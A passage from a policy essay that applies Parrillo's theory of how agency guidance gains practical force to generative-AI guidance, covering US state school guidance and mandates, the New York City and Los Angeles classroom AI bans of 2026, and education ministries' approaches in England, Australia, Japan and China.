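Even if the clinic's lawyers were certain of winning, ignoring the guidance would cost it an expected $10,000 in legal costs, so it would comply with a document it believed to be legally wrong. The factory could face a fine a hundred times larger and still save money by ignoring the guidance, since its expected cost would rise only to $2,050.

The factory resembles many of the firms that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates. Parrillo's interviewees estimated that OSHA had enough inspectors to visit the average employer about once a century, and its fines were often between $3,000 and $5,000. A man who had worked at OSHA for 29 years said that the average manufacturer or construction company followed its guidance "not at all". Others said that nobody really knew.

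The clinic is closer to a Medicare provider. The government bars three to four thousand people and firms a year from federal health programmes, which has forced some hospitals to close. The formula understates a threat like this because a business that could go bankrupt cannot plan around the average outcome, and may accept any settlement it is offered.

Only four interviewees mentioned judges' deference to agencies as a reason to follow guidance. The Supreme Court's decision to limit that deference in *Loper Bright* may therefore change companies' behaviour less than lawyers expect.

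### Why agencies rarely make exceptions

A firm could escape this pressure if the agency agreed to an exception. Agencies are supposed to consider such requests with an open mind, but they often refuse, mainly because others want them to be consistent. If the EPA settles with one company on easier terms than its guidance suggests, competitors that settled earlier will complain. Adam Kushner, the EPA's former head of civil enforcement, told companies that they might find the penalty policy arbitrary, but that it was "equal arbitrariness" for everyone. Members of Congress and journalists may also suspect a favour. Career officials at the agency that runs Medicare believed that "saying 'no' to everybody is fair", according to a former division director. They also feared that one exception would bring many more requests.

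Officials also have less work to do if they refuse a company's alternative to the guidance. Before accepting it, they have to investigate whether it is safe, because they cannot simply take the company's word, and a busy superior often has to approve the result. The Army Corps of Engineers makes about 45,000 decisions a year on whether land falls under the Clean Water Act, so its field staff work from a checklist.

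Parrillo's preferred solution is *principled flexibility*. The agency publishes a written explanation for each exception and applies the same reasoning to similar cases later. Suppose a government department forbids its staff to paste documents into a chatbot, and its translators ask to use one for press releases. The department could agree because the text is already public, and publish that reason. Its statisticians could then use a chatbot for published tables on the same grounds, but its lawyers could not use one for confidential advice.

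This takes time and money, and the first applicant pays to make a case that others can use for free. Parrillo therefore wants agencies to concentrate on the documents that put the most pressure on people. He is least sympathetic to officials who refuse exceptions just because they think their guidance is right, and he thinks they should make a regulation instead.

### Three readers of guidance on generative AI

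The next table uses Parrillo's four sources to predict how strongly guidance should affect a maker of diagnostic software, a classroom teacher and a civil servant. These are predictions from his theory, not findings.

| Source of pressure | Maker of diagnostic software | Classroom teacher | Civil servant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-approval | Strong if a regulator must approve the product before sale | Weak, unless the school decides which tools staff may use | Strong if the department must approve a tool first |
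| Continuous monitoring | Strong for a company that will seek approval again | Weak, because nobody watches her plan lessons | Strong on office computers, weak on a private phone |
| Compliance staff | Strong in a large company, weaker in a start-up | Weak, perhaps one data protection officer for the school | Fairly strong, through legal and security staff |
| Enforcement after the fact | Strong, since the company could lose the right to sell | Weak, unless she also breaks privacy law or her employer's rules | Strong if an internal directive lets her employer discipline her |
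| Likely effect of guidance | Close to that of a regulation | Mostly that of advice | Close to that of a regulation if her own department issues it as a directive |

On this theory, guidance on generative AI should bind in practice when its readers need the issuing body's approval or goodwill. Such readers include makers of medical software awaiting approval, banks under regular examination, and officials following their own department's instructions. The guidance should have much less effect on teachers, pupils, and doctors who use a general-purpose chatbot on their own initiative. If a regulator decided that software for drafting medical notes needed no approval, the maker would lose much of its reason to follow the regulator's guidance, even if the text did not change.

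The effect should also vary within a single document. A school that ignores a recommendation with no law behind it, such as a minimum age, cannot lose a case over it, so *q* is zero.

People need no pressure to follow guidance that permits what they already want to do. A teacher who wants to use a chatbot, for example, will gladly follow guidance that allows it. Parrillo worries that permissive guidance can harm the people a law was meant to protect, since they rarely take part in individual cases. He suggests that agencies consult them, or groups that represent them, when writing the guidance. For a document on chatbots in schools, that would mean consulting pupils and parents.

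### Chen's criticism

The prediction about teachers may be wrong. In *A "Worm's Eye" View of the Practical Effect of Guidance*, Ming Hsu Chen asks, "Where are the instances of strong compliance despite weak enforcement?" She objects that Parrillo's main examples come from profit-driven industries, where one would expect compliance to depend on costs.

Chen cites research showing that schools closely followed guidance on language and sexual harassment from the US Department of Education's Office for Civil Rights, although the guidance was not binding and the office did not litigate. She thinks that people also cooperate because they share a regulator's values or respect its officials. When they do not, even threats may fail, as when some cities defied federal immigration policy at the risk of losing federal money.

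Parrillo's eight areas do not include education, as Chen points out, but schools face some of the incentives he describes. Many depend on federal funds that the department can threaten to withdraw, as it did over diversity programmes in 2025. Parrillo's interviews also contain some of the motives Chen finds missing. The general counsel of a large company described factory staff who felt that "when the government tells you to do something, you do it".

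According to Chen's theory, teachers may follow advice that nobody enforces if they trust its source and agree with its purpose. They might handle pupils' data carefully to protect the children, but ignore a rule about recording every use of a chatbot. Only surveys and audits of what teachers do can test this.

Neither theory applies to people who have never seen the guidance. David Vladeck, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, told Parrillo about small phone app developers who wanted to obey the law but did not know what it required. Lawsuits against other companies had no effect on them, so he thought the commission had to reach them directly. Many teachers may also be willing to follow guidance on generative AI but not know what it says.

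### Inspectors, professional bodies and insurers

Other institutions, most obviously inspectorates, can add pressure that the author of the guidance lacks. An academic who had worked for both American workplace-safety agencies told Parrillo that federal inspectors visited each mine four times a year and gave guidance "all the time", while most other employers never met an OSHA inspector. A school inspectorate could have a similar influence if it asked every school for its chatbot policy, though it would still see little of what each teacher did.

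Professional discipline reaches individuals more directly. A doctor who ignores her regulator's guidance may have to defend her conduct before it, and even a small risk is serious when she could lose her career. British professional regulators, however, have so far given their members little to follow. *How to guide and regulate for health and social care professionals* (2026), from the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees these regulators, found only limited guidance for people using AI in health and social care, aimed at a few disciplines such as radiography. In a separate summary, the Professional Standards Authority (2026) recommends that new guidance begin by helping professionals apply their existing standards. It also notes that some care professionals belong to no regulated profession or accredited register, which leaves their employers to set the rules.

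Insurers could make cover conditional on following guidance, much as a hospital can write guidance into purchasing contracts. There is little sign yet that they have done so. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a law firm's note on clinical negligence, still urged insurers to check their policies for "silent AI", meaning AI-related losses that a policy neither clearly covers nor excludes.

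### Guidance as evidence of reasonable care

Guidance can also matter in negligence claims, where someone sues over harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Legal Futures' *The evolving standard* explains that English courts start from the 1957 *Bolam* case, under which a professional is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of professional opinion accepts as proper. A later case, *Bolitho*, added that this opinion must withstand logical analysis. Guidance helps a court decide what responsible professionals do, but it does not settle the question.

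In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which clarifies how English law treats new technologies, applied these principles to AI. The Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce, and the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos chairs it (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The taskforce's statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. Courts will need expert evidence about what a reasonable professional would have done, and they will consider any regulatory guidelines as part of that assessment.

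Suppose guidance tells doctors to check a chatbot's suggestions against the patient's records. A doctor skips the check, prescribes the wrong drug, and the patient sues. The patient's lawyers can use the guidance to argue that the doctor fell below the proper standard. The doctor can reply that a responsible body of doctors would have done the same, and the court will ask whether that practice makes sense. The patient must also show that a proper check would probably have prevented the harm. The guidance has raised *q* in the formula, even if its issuer cannot enforce it.

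Guidance can also count against people who avoid AI. Whether a professional was negligent in not using it would depend partly on "professional bodies' regulations and/or guidance (if any)", according to a statement quoted in Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI*. The statement gives the example of a radiologist who does not use an effective tool for finding tumours.

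Hospitals have their own reason to make staff follow guidance. Clyde & Co explain that an NHS trust still owes patients a duty of care when it uses AI, and is unlikely to escape liability by blaming a defective tool. A teacher has less to fear from a negligence claim, because it would be hard to prove that a chatbot's poor feedback on an essay had injured a pupil.

The taskforce's statement itself has no legal force, but English judges have adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. Few cases about AI have reached the courts, as Vos notes in his foreword, so it is unclear how much weight judges will give a ministry's advice compared with a professional body's.

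## What became of school AI guidance in the United States?

In autumn 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release, California and Oregon were nearly the only American states offering schools official guidance on AI. A year later 23 states did. By September 2026 at least 37 states and the District of Columbia had published guidance, and at least 13 states had passed laws on AI in education, according to *As students use AI to cheat, state guidelines offer teachers little help* (2026), a review by the non-profit education news outlet Chalkbeat. That same month the country's two largest school districts, New York City and Los Angeles, stopped most of their pupils from using generative AI at school.

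### Counting the states

Published counts of states with school AI guidance are inconsistent. Britten (2026), in *Study*, gives more than 28 states for early 2025, but Ballotpedia's *AI guidance issued by state departments of education* lists 27 for August 2025. Boser and Hensley (2026), in *What States Get Wrong In Their AI Education Guidance*, counted 34 states and Puerto Rico in January 2026.

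Trackers' counts probably differ partly because they disagree about whose documents to include. Ballotpedia counts only those from state education departments. A non-profit organisation led the writing in Colorado, and a university institute led it in Arizona (Harrison, Pangelinan and Dusseault, 2026, *Leading Through Uncertainty*). Both education departments advised on the texts and endorse them online, so a tracker could reasonably include either state or leave it out. Trackers also have to decide whether a task force's report is guidance and how substantial a document must be to count. Chalkbeat's list runs from short web pages to a 400-page text from Illinois. On any of these definitions, well over half the states went from having no guidance to having some within three years.

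### What the documents contain

Chalkbeat's reporter found much the same material in many of the guidance documents. They define types of AI, stress that humans should stay in charge, and link to outside resources, including some that big AI companies supported. They devote more space to AI literacy and saving teachers time than to cheating, which often gets a page or a few paragraphs. Boser and Hensley had already complained that state guidance was "heavy on frameworks and glossaries" and light on policies that a school could act on.

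A teacher who suspects that a chatbot wrote an essay will mostly learn from state guidance what not to do. More than a third of states warn schools not to rely solely on detection software, because it can flag a pupil's own writing as AI-generated. A 2023 study found that detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English-test essays by non-native speakers, according to *Ohio’s July 1, 2026 School AI Policy Deadline* (2026), a briefing by the law firm KJK. Those detectors are now old, but a school that punishes pupils based on a newer detector still has to show that the newer one works.

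California offers districts a list of questions to consider when they write their own rules on academic integrity. Massachusetts suggests that pupils add an "AI Used" section to their papers explaining how and when they used AI, according to GBH's *Massachusetts educators get new guidance for age of AI* (2025). This gives honest pupils a clear way to follow the rules but does little about dishonest ones.

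Justin Reich, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, partly defended the states, telling Chalkbeat that they have no evidence-based policy to recommend. "We do not know what to do," he said. That explains why the guidance contains no reliable method of detecting cheating, but not why so little of it covers ways to make cheating harder. Some teachers already have students do more graded work in class with pencil and paper, and a library director in western New York suggested oral assignments. States could describe the advantages and drawbacks of both without claiming to have solved the problem.

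Vague guidance also stays current for longer. Staff at state education agencies told Harrison and colleagues that they feared their documents would soon be out of date, and one said that within six months "everything that I'm saying now could be obsolete".

Local boards may not settle the details left to them. In July 2026 Sara Brescia, a school board member in Manassas, Virginia, proposed a rule against passing off AI-generated work as one's own, with penalties up to expulsion. Her colleagues voted it down. One worried that the rule would burden teachers without giving them tools to identify such work. Brescia told Chalkbeat that the district's code of conduct still doesn't cover the subject.

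### What districts did with the advice

Few districts cite their state's guidance. Britten coded the policies of 122 districts and schools in 38 states. Although 63% of them were in states with official guidance, only 19 of the 122 (15.6%) referred to it. Even if all 19 were in states with guidance, they would be only a quarter of those that had any to cite. Some may have borrowed from their state's guidance without citing it, so it may have had more influence than the citations show.

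The most common policy, in 44% of the sample, allowed pupils to use AI only with their teacher's permission. About a quarter restricted AI tightly or banned it, so New York and Los Angeles were not the first districts to do so.

Virginia relied on advice for more than two years. In January 2024 an executive order directed the state to issue guidelines on AI in schools. In June 2026 researchers looked for public documents from 50 of Virginia's 131 school divisions (districts). *AI Is Already in Virginia’s Classrooms. The Rulebook Is Still Being Written* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that 19 had a formal AI policy and 27 had published guidelines. Twenty had neither. Some of the documents echoed the order's language, including the principle "Do not Harm", so the state's text did reach some divisions. But only two of the 23 rural divisions had a policy, and the researchers found teacher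 training in only eight of the 19 divisions with a policy.

These results are preliminary. The sample includes the 15 largest divisions, which probably makes the state look better than it is, but some divisions may keep their rules on password-protected sites. In 2026, before the final figures were available, Virginia's legislature required every school board to have a policy.

### Laws that order someone to write a policy

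Most of the state laws are guidance mandates. The table covers six of them and relies mainly on a summary by the Education Commission of the States, an organisation that advises state policymakers. "None mentioned" means the summary describes no check or penalty.

| Law | Who must write what | Who checks, and what happens on default |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee H.B. 1630 / S.B. 1711 (2024) | School districts, charter schools and public colleges: a policy on AI in teaching and assignments | Districts and charter schools report their policies and enforcement methods to the state education department. No penalty mentioned. |
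| Ohio H.B. 96 (2025) | The education department: a model policy. Districts, charter schools and STEM schools: a policy by 1 July 2026 | The section on AI policies names no checker and no penalty. |
| Arkansas H.B. 1958 (2025) | Public bodies, including school districts: a policy that defines authorised uses and leaves final decisions to a human employee | None mentioned |
| Illinois S.B. 1920 (2025) | The state board of education: guidance for districts and teachers by 1 July 2026 | None mentioned |
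| Idaho S.B. 1227 (2026) | The education department: a statewide framework. Districts and charter schools: a policy | None mentioned |
| Virginia H.B. 1186 / S.B. 394 (2026) | The education department: guidance. School boards: policies consistent with it | Boards must enforce their own policies. No outside check or penalty mentioned. |

Tennessee required districts to adopt AI policies a year before Ohio did, although KJK calls Ohio the first state to turn AI guidance into a statutory duty. Tennessee also required districts to report to its education department, so the department could tell which ones had complied.

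The Virginia law comes closest to making the guidance itself binding. School boards could ignore the 2024 guidelines, but their policies must now be consistent with whatever the department publishes. How much this changes depends on the department, which can write guidance so general that almost any policy fits it. In Illinois, by contrast, the duty falls only on the state board, which released its guidance on 9 July 2026, eight days late. The Illinois State Board of Education's *ISBE Releases Statewide Guidance on Artificial Intelligence in Schools* (2026) describes "informed local decision-making" as one of the guidance's aims.

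A few states have gone further and regulated the use of AI directly. Oklahoma's 2026 act requires every district to adopt a policy before the 2027–28 school year and forbids schools to use AI as the primary basis for grading, discipline or placement. Parents can opt their children out of AI tools without academic penalty. Nevada has barred schools from using AI to do the mental-health work of counsellors and psychologists.

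The six mandates leave it unclear what happens if a district does nothing. Under a West Virginia bill, the state's model policy would automatically apply to any district that had not adopted its own by July 2027, and some state funding would depend on compliance. In June, FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026) covered 71 bills on classroom AI in 27 states, including this one. Eleven had become law by then, but the tracker did not list the West Virginia bill among them.

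### Ohio's deadline

Ohio's mandate grew out of earlier guidance. The state published a toolkit for districts in February 2024. That November, a coalition of educators, businesses and officials recommended that every district adopt an AI policy and listed what it should cover, including privacy, permitted uses and agreements with software vendors. The legislature made adopting a policy mandatory in the 2025 budget, according to the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *AI Model Policy for Ohio Districts and Schools*. It omitted the coalition's list, requiring each district to have a policy on "the use of artificial intelligence" without specifying what the policy must contain.

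The department's model policy is a template with a blank for the district's name. Under it, pupils may use AI only where a teacher explicitly allows it, and may not use it to replace their own effort. Districts should set procedures for investigating suspected misuse, but the policy doesn't suggest any, as Government Technology's *Ohio's School AI Policy Expected to Evolve With Technology* points out. In KJK's reading, a board complies with the law if it fills in the district's name and adopts the policy.

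A school that follows Ohio's model exactly may still have a legal problem. In *William A.*, a 2025 case from Tennessee that also binds federal courts in Ohio, an appeals court considered a dyslexic pupil who had graduated with good marks but could not read. He had dictated topics into a computer, had a program such as ChatGPT write the papers, and run the results through a grammar checker. The court held that his district had denied him the education that federal disability law guarantees, because such aids hid his difficulty without teaching him to read. AI was only one of several aids in the case, but a school following Ohio's model could make the same mistake, because the model includes no guidance on how to distinguish a tool that builds a skill from one that hides its absence.

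There seems to be no public count of how many Ohio districts met the deadline or copied the model, possibly because the section on AI policies does not require districts to send their policies to anyone. Children Info Bank reported that many districts had no formal policy before the deadline, and that the state's school boards association saw no clear trend in whether schools were adopting its templates. Columbus adopted its own policy in March 2026 and steers staff towards Microsoft's Copilot and away from consumer chatbots for anything involving pupils' information. *How are central Ohio school districts implementing the state's AI policy requirement?* (Haq, 2026) reported in late September that each district was carrying out its policy in its own way.

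### Why legislatures left the content open

The usual explanation is local control. Many agency officials told Harrison and colleagues that they had neither the authority to impose rules on districts nor the staff to enforce them. One said, "we can only offer suggestions at the state level". Only seven of the 28 states and territories in their survey had issued binding rules for districts or planned to. The survey probably overstates activity, because states already working on AI were more likely to answer.

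This explains the agencies' caution better than that of the legislatures, which do have the authority. Respect for local decisions did not keep Ohio's legislators from requiring every district to ban pupils' phones during the school day by January 2026, in the same budget that let districts write whatever they liked about AI.

Legislators had much longer to think about phones, since the first state restrictions on phones in schools came 16 years after the iPhone's release in 2007. With AI, they had little evidence about which classroom uses help or harm, and some of them wanted pupils to use it. Andrew Brenner, who chairs the Ohio Senate's education committee, told the Dayton Daily News that he used AI himself and that pupils should use it ethically and productively. Chalkbeat was more critical, writing that lawmakers have often "absolved themselves from making tough decisions". Both explanations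 can be true, since a legislator who does not know the right rule may also be glad to avoid blame for a wrong one.

State mandates seem to lead school districts to write AI policies, though those policies may or may not be useful to teachers. Britten concludes that districts adopt policies when state law requires them, but do so inconsistently when the state only advises it. She doesn't publish the comparison behind this, but it would be surprising if a legal requirement had no effect on how many districts have a policy.

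### The federal government

The federal government has mostly encouraged schools to use AI. An April 2025 executive order set up a White House task force on AI education and prioritized teacher training, and the Department of Education later made AI a priority in awarding grants. In November 2024, under the previous administration, the department's Office for Civil Rights had warned schools that some uses of AI, such as drafting plans for disabled pupils, could amount to discrimination. The department has since rescinded that guidance, KJK notes, although the statutes it interpreted are still in force.

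In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aims to restrict state AI laws that conflict with his administration's policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. It created a task force to challenge such laws and told agencies to consider whether they could withhold grants from states that passed them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and this one did not stop Idaho, Maryland, Oklahoma, Utah and Virginia from passing laws on AI in schools in 2026. Laws that require school AI guidance may not be a major target of the order, because they impose few duties on AI companies. Ohio officials even presented their model policy at a meeting of the White House's education task force.

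### New York City bans chatbots twice

New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023, within weeks of its release. In May the chancellor, David Banks, lifted the block and said that the city, in its initial fear, had overlooked the technology's potential. Teachers did not receive written guidance until almost three years later.

New York City Public Schools (2026) released its draft AI guidance on 24 March 2026, under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and a new chancellor, Kamar Samuels. The draft encouraged teachers to try AI for lesson plans and school communications but prohibited its use for grading or discipline, according to ArcaMax. Staff could check on an online portal whether the city had approved a tool. Approved tools came with conditions, including human oversight and age limits, and staff could not enter personal information into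 them, News 12 New York reported.

More than 1,500 parents, educators and campaigners signed a petition for a ban. In April the city shelved plans for a high school devoted to AI (The Star, *AI high school is put on hold after parental backlash*, 2026). In May Samuels admitted that "we missed the mark" (headline of Chalkbeat's *NYC Chancellor Kamar Samuels pledges stronger AI guardrails*, 2026). In June, 29 of the 51 City Council members called for an immediate pause, saying that the draft failed to address potential risks (Fordham, *NYC council members urge pause on AI rollout in schools*, 2026).

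By then the department had received almost 6,500 comments, and it postponed the final version. Chalkbeat reported that officials blamed the delay partly on a "shifting national conversation". In July Samuels asked principals to stop buying educational software until the guidance was ready.

On 2 September, eight days before the start of the school year, Mamdani and Samuels announced a one-year moratorium. It bars pupils in the city's classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade, which ends at about age 14, from using generative AI. That covers nearly 600,000 children, or about two-thirds of enrolment, according to MeriTalk SLG. High schools can use AI in limited pilots. Companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, are banned in every grade. Teachers may still plan lessons with approved tools. A separate part of the policy allows no individual screen use through second grade and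 recommends daily maximums of 30 minutes for grades three to five and 45 minutes for grades six to eight, according to *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*.

The moratorium is an internal directive, although the department's website still lists it under "Guidance on Artificial Intelligence". The city can enforce it by disciplining staff or through the software, which it controls. Officials said they were disabling AI features in 38 programs already in use, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026). They did not name the programs or explain how they would decide how much AI is too much.

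### Los Angeles and other districts

Hours after New York's announcement, Los Angeles barred all its pupils, including those in high school, from using AI on district-owned devices for the 2026–27 school year. Education Week (2026) reported that the district will use the year to consider how to bring the technology back. A few months earlier, the district had limited screen time by grade and stopped its youngest pupils from using digital devices. In Chicago, school board candidates were lining up to sign a pledge on AI in schools, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026).

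In Houston, by contrast, the guidance gives pupils different permissions depending on their age, and the district has a partnership with OpenAI that provides an education version of ChatGPT, according to Tech Policy Press' *In the US, Caution Rules on AI Ahead of K12 School Year*.

### Did guidance fail, or did local politics change?

One interpretation of the bans is that parents and politicians tried guidance and found it inadequate. New York had allowed chatbots since 2023 without telling schools how to use them. When the guidance came, a majority of the City Council thought it did not address the risks, and the chancellor largely agreed. City officials also admitted that they had little hard data on how much AI their schools were using, so they could not have shown that pupils were using it safely. Elsewhere, state documents offered little help with the problem teachers complained about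 most.

The other reading is that the guidance hardly mattered, because the politics had changed. New York City's guidance was still a draft when the ban came, and New York State had published none of its own, so there was no guidance in force that could have failed in classrooms. Merod (2026), in *A summer of AI bans in schools*, traces both bans to grassroots groups of parents, teachers and other residents. These groups were part of a wider reaction against technology in schools, in which states banned phones and both cities restricted screens. New York's mayor, Mamdani, who says he does not use AI, also told reporters he had "yet to see a study" showing benefits for younger pupils, apart from industry-sponsored research, Fortune's *Mamdani to New York City kids no AI until high school* (2026) reported. The evidence is more mixed than he suggested. Louisiana required independent research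 in its pilots of AI tools for reading and maths, and Harrison and colleagues say that early results were positive.

Houston also fits the political explanation. Texas took over the district in 2023 and appointed its board, so the district's leaders have less to fear from local parents than a mayor or an elected board does. But one district is weak evidence, and Houston differs from New York in many other ways.

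The political explanation fits the timing better. Opposition grew quickly enough in the summer of 2026 for New York officials to cite it as a reason for delay, while state guidance itself had not become any worse. Weak guidance probably made the opposition harder to answer, because officials could not point to clear limits that already protected children.

New York City invited public comment on its draft guidance, and the replies helped turn a permissive document into a ban, which is an unusual effect for guidance. Publishing the policy was enough to reopen it, though Cortez thought it might take a disaster to reopen a stale informal policy.

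The ban may not last either. The first one ended after four months, and this one expires after a year unless the city renews it. Unless officials find out before then how much AI their schools were using and what pupils learned from it, they will have to make the next decision with much the same evidence as they had for this one.

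## What did education ministries in other countries do?

Like New York City, five Australian states blocked ChatGPT in government schools in early 2023, but later that year Australia's education ministers agreed a national framework that allows generative AI. Japan replaced its temporary guidelines with a fuller version. China told primary schools not to let pupils use chatbots on their own. England wrote separate guidance for the companies that sell AI products to schools, and by November 2026 it was consulting on a certification scheme that could become compulsory.

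### UNESCO's minimum age

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published guidance on generative AI in September 2023. It had surveyed more than 450 schools and universities that spring and found that fewer than 10% had a policy or formal guidance for it. UNESCO advised governments to set a minimum age of 13 for unsupervised conversations with chatbots, and noted that many commentators preferred 16. UNESCO cannot require its member states to follow this advice.

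It is hard to tell how much influence the proposal had. England's first statement (March 2023) and Japan's first guidelines (July 2023) came out before it. The seven governments that recommended a minimum age in the survey by Vidal and colleagues could have taken it from elsewhere. OpenAI's terms already required users to be at least 13, the age below which American privacy law gives children's data special protection.

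### Four countries compared

| Country | Main texts | Pupils' age | Pupils' data | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | Non-binding policy paper for schools (2023, since revised) and product standards for suppliers (2025, revised 2026) | No national minimum. Filters should suit the learner's age. | Data protection law applies. Suppliers need a lawful basis to train models on personal data. | No official check of products yet. The government is consulting on certification. |
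| Australia | Non-binding framework for school systems, agreed by education ministers (2023) | No national minimum | Privacy law applies | State education departments and other school authorities |
| Japan | Non-binding guidelines for schools and local education boards (2023, replaced in December 2024) | Each product's own age limit, with extra caution in primary schools | Users should not enter personal information | Local education boards |
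| China | Guidelines for schools, teachers and pupils (May 2025) | Primary pupils may not use open-ended text generation on their own | Teachers and pupils may not enter personal information | Local education authorities, through lists of approved tools |

Australia's bans had limited reach. The states could block a website only on government school networks, but more than a third of Australian pupils attend other schools, and many of the rest had phones. South Australia never imposed a ban and instead tested its own chatbot, built with Microsoft. New South Wales later built one designed to answer pupils with guiding questions rather than finished work. The national framework, which applied from the 2024 school year, consists of broad principles on matters such as fairness, transparency and privacy. The ministers promised to review it at least every 12 months. This is a mild version of the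 timing rules Cortez recommended, because a review, unlike an expiry date, can leave an outdated text in place.

Japan's education ministry said in 2023 that its guidelines neither banned generative AI nor required anyone to use it. It listed inappropriate uses, such as handing in a chatbot's work as one's own, and encouraged a limited number of pilot schools to experiment. The December 2024 version was still only advice, but it dropped the word "temporary" from the title and gave separate guidance to teachers, pupils and education boards. The ministry remained especially cautious about primary pupils using the tools directly. It tried things out and then rewrote the document, which is roughly how a temporary policy should develop if uncertainty was the reason for it.

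China's guidelines are worded much more strictly. Primary pupils may see a teacher use a chatbot in class but may not use its open-ended functions alone, while older pupils get more freedom. Pupils may not submit generated text as their homework, and teachers may not let AI take over their teaching. Chinese primary school usually ends at about 12, so the restriction comes close to UNESCO's proposed age limit, though it doesn't name an age. A committee under the education ministry wrote the text, which has less legal force than its wording suggests. The binding duties fall on companies under the Interim Measures of 2023, which require them, among other things, to prevent minors from becoming over-reliant on their services.

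Poorer countries had published fewer documents for teachers. Ukraine, which the World Bank still classed as lower-middle-income at the time, released draft recommendations for schools in May 2024. Its education and digital ministries produced them jointly, and they too were advisory.

### England's standards for suppliers

England's Department for Education first addressed schools, in the 2023 policy paper that explained how existing law applied to chatbots, and then turned to suppliers. During 2024, officials reviewed research, interviewed experts and held a ministerial roundtable with technology companies, according to *Generative AI in Education* (2026), a slide presentation on the project. The education secretary said the companies included Google and Microsoft (Department for Education, *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*).

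The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025), published on 22 January 2025, listed "product safety expectations". These described outcomes, such as reliably keeping harmful content away from children, and left suppliers to decide how to achieve them. The department then consulted more experts and held discussions in schools with over 1,000 pupils. On 19 January 2026 it published a revised version, *Generative AI* (2026), which is far more specific about how a product should behave.

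Under the 2026 text, if a pupil asks a tutoring chatbot to solve 3x + 5 = 20, the chatbot should by default ask her to attempt a first step, then offer a hint, and show the full solution only after she has made a genuine attempt. If she clicks a button that reveals the solution or pastes text into the answer box, the product should detect this as "cognitive offloading", or handing her thinking to the machine, and report it to her teacher. It should also avoid phrases such as "I think", which might suggest that it is a person, and should not try to build a personal relationship with her.

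The document is equally detailed on safety monitoring. Before activating a product, a supplier should obtain contact details for the school's safeguarding lead, who is responsible for child protection. The product should record what pupils type and alert staff if a pupil seeks harmful content or discloses something worrying. Teachers should also receive data on how long each pupil uses the product and how emotionally engaged the pupil is with it, but not the content of those exchanges. This amount of surveillance is in tension with the document's promotion of privacy, and the department reminds suppliers that children should know when someone is monitoring them.

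The Department for Education renamed its "expectations" as "standards", according to govdiff's *Generative AI* (2026), a record of edits to government web pages. It attributed the revision to changes linked to the Online Safety Act and to emerging risks from generative AI. The page is still classified as guidance, but Olivia Bailey, a junior minister at the department, told Parliament that month that the standards set out the safeguards AI developers "must meet".

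She was right about some of the standards, because another law requires much the same thing. The Department for Education lists relevant legislation under most headings, including data protection law under privacy and the Online Safety Act under filtering, but none under cognitive development. The new rules on hints and genuine attempts are the most original part of the document and have the least legal backing. A supplier may therefore face a regulator if its chatbot leaks pupils' data, but probably not if it does their homework for them.

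The standards are also hard to interpret. For instance, what counts as a genuine attempt may differ between a dyslexic eight-year-old and a sixth-former. The department is working with the University of Oxford on an online resource to show "what these standards mean in practice", and the university's *Call for Submissions* invites people to send in imagined examples. The department's need for examples from the public suggests that suppliers could reasonably read the standards in different ways.

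### Generative AI enters the safeguarding rules

Schools in England have a firmer duty than their suppliers. *Keeping Children Safe in Education*, the national child-protection guidance, is statutory, so all schools and colleges must have regard to it, as the then education secretary told MPs in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 12th February 2026* (2026). The 2025 edition already covered generative AI as part of online safety, according to *Safe and effective use of generative AI in education*, a guide from the tutoring company Third Space Learning.

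According to the Department for Education's *Keeping children safe in education 2026* (2026), the department consulted on the next edition from 12 February to 22 April 2026. It published the final text on 7 July, and the new edition took effect on 1 September. *KCSIE 2026*, a briefing for computing teachers by Peters (2026), explains that the edition places more emphasis on AI but creates no completely new safeguarding duty. The more practical change may be that schools now have to review their filtering and monitoring systems every year, which SWGfL's *Keeping Children Safe in Education 2026* highlights. In *Keeping children safe in the age of AI*, the law firm HCR Law advises that this review must explicitly consider how the school uses generative AI. It also tells schools to update their child-protection policies to cover deepfakes and emotional dependency on AI tools.

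This is a partial case of hardening, because schools now have a legal duty that includes considering the risks of generative AI, but the duty concerns safety. It does not cover how teachers should mark essays that a chatbot may have written, or whether they should use chatbots at all. Separate statutory guidance on relationships and sex education, in force since September 2026, adds lessons on identifying deepfakes, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Education*.

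The arrangement puts much of the burden on schools. If a chatbot shows a child something harmful, the school may have to explain whether it had regard to the safeguarding guidance, even if the supplier ignored the product standards. In *The DfE's new materials dangerously underplay AI's risks*, the Cambridge researchers Rycroft-Smith and Macey similarly argued that the Department for Education's support materials for teachers assume schools will use AI and "effectively transfer responsibility for all of its risks onto schools". The department's staff training, *Safe use of generative AI in education module 3* (2025), supports their point. It tells school staff always to follow the product standards, although the department wrote these mainly for developers.

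Teachers have few ways of checking that a product meets the product standards. When an MP asked whether the department was ensuring that schools and parents knew about and consented to AI features built into platforms such as Google Workspace, Bailey replied that any use of AI by pupils "should be carefully considered and assessed" and referred to the standards (Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education* (2026) reproduces the exchange). The EDDS Institute, which audited ten educational technology platforms, told MPs that existing checks rely on documents and do not test whether systems work safely in real conditions. It wants independent audits instead. The institute has an interest in recommending audits because it carries them out, but a supplier's privacy notice is a poor guide to what its chatbot will say to a child.

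### "Much clearer rules of the road"

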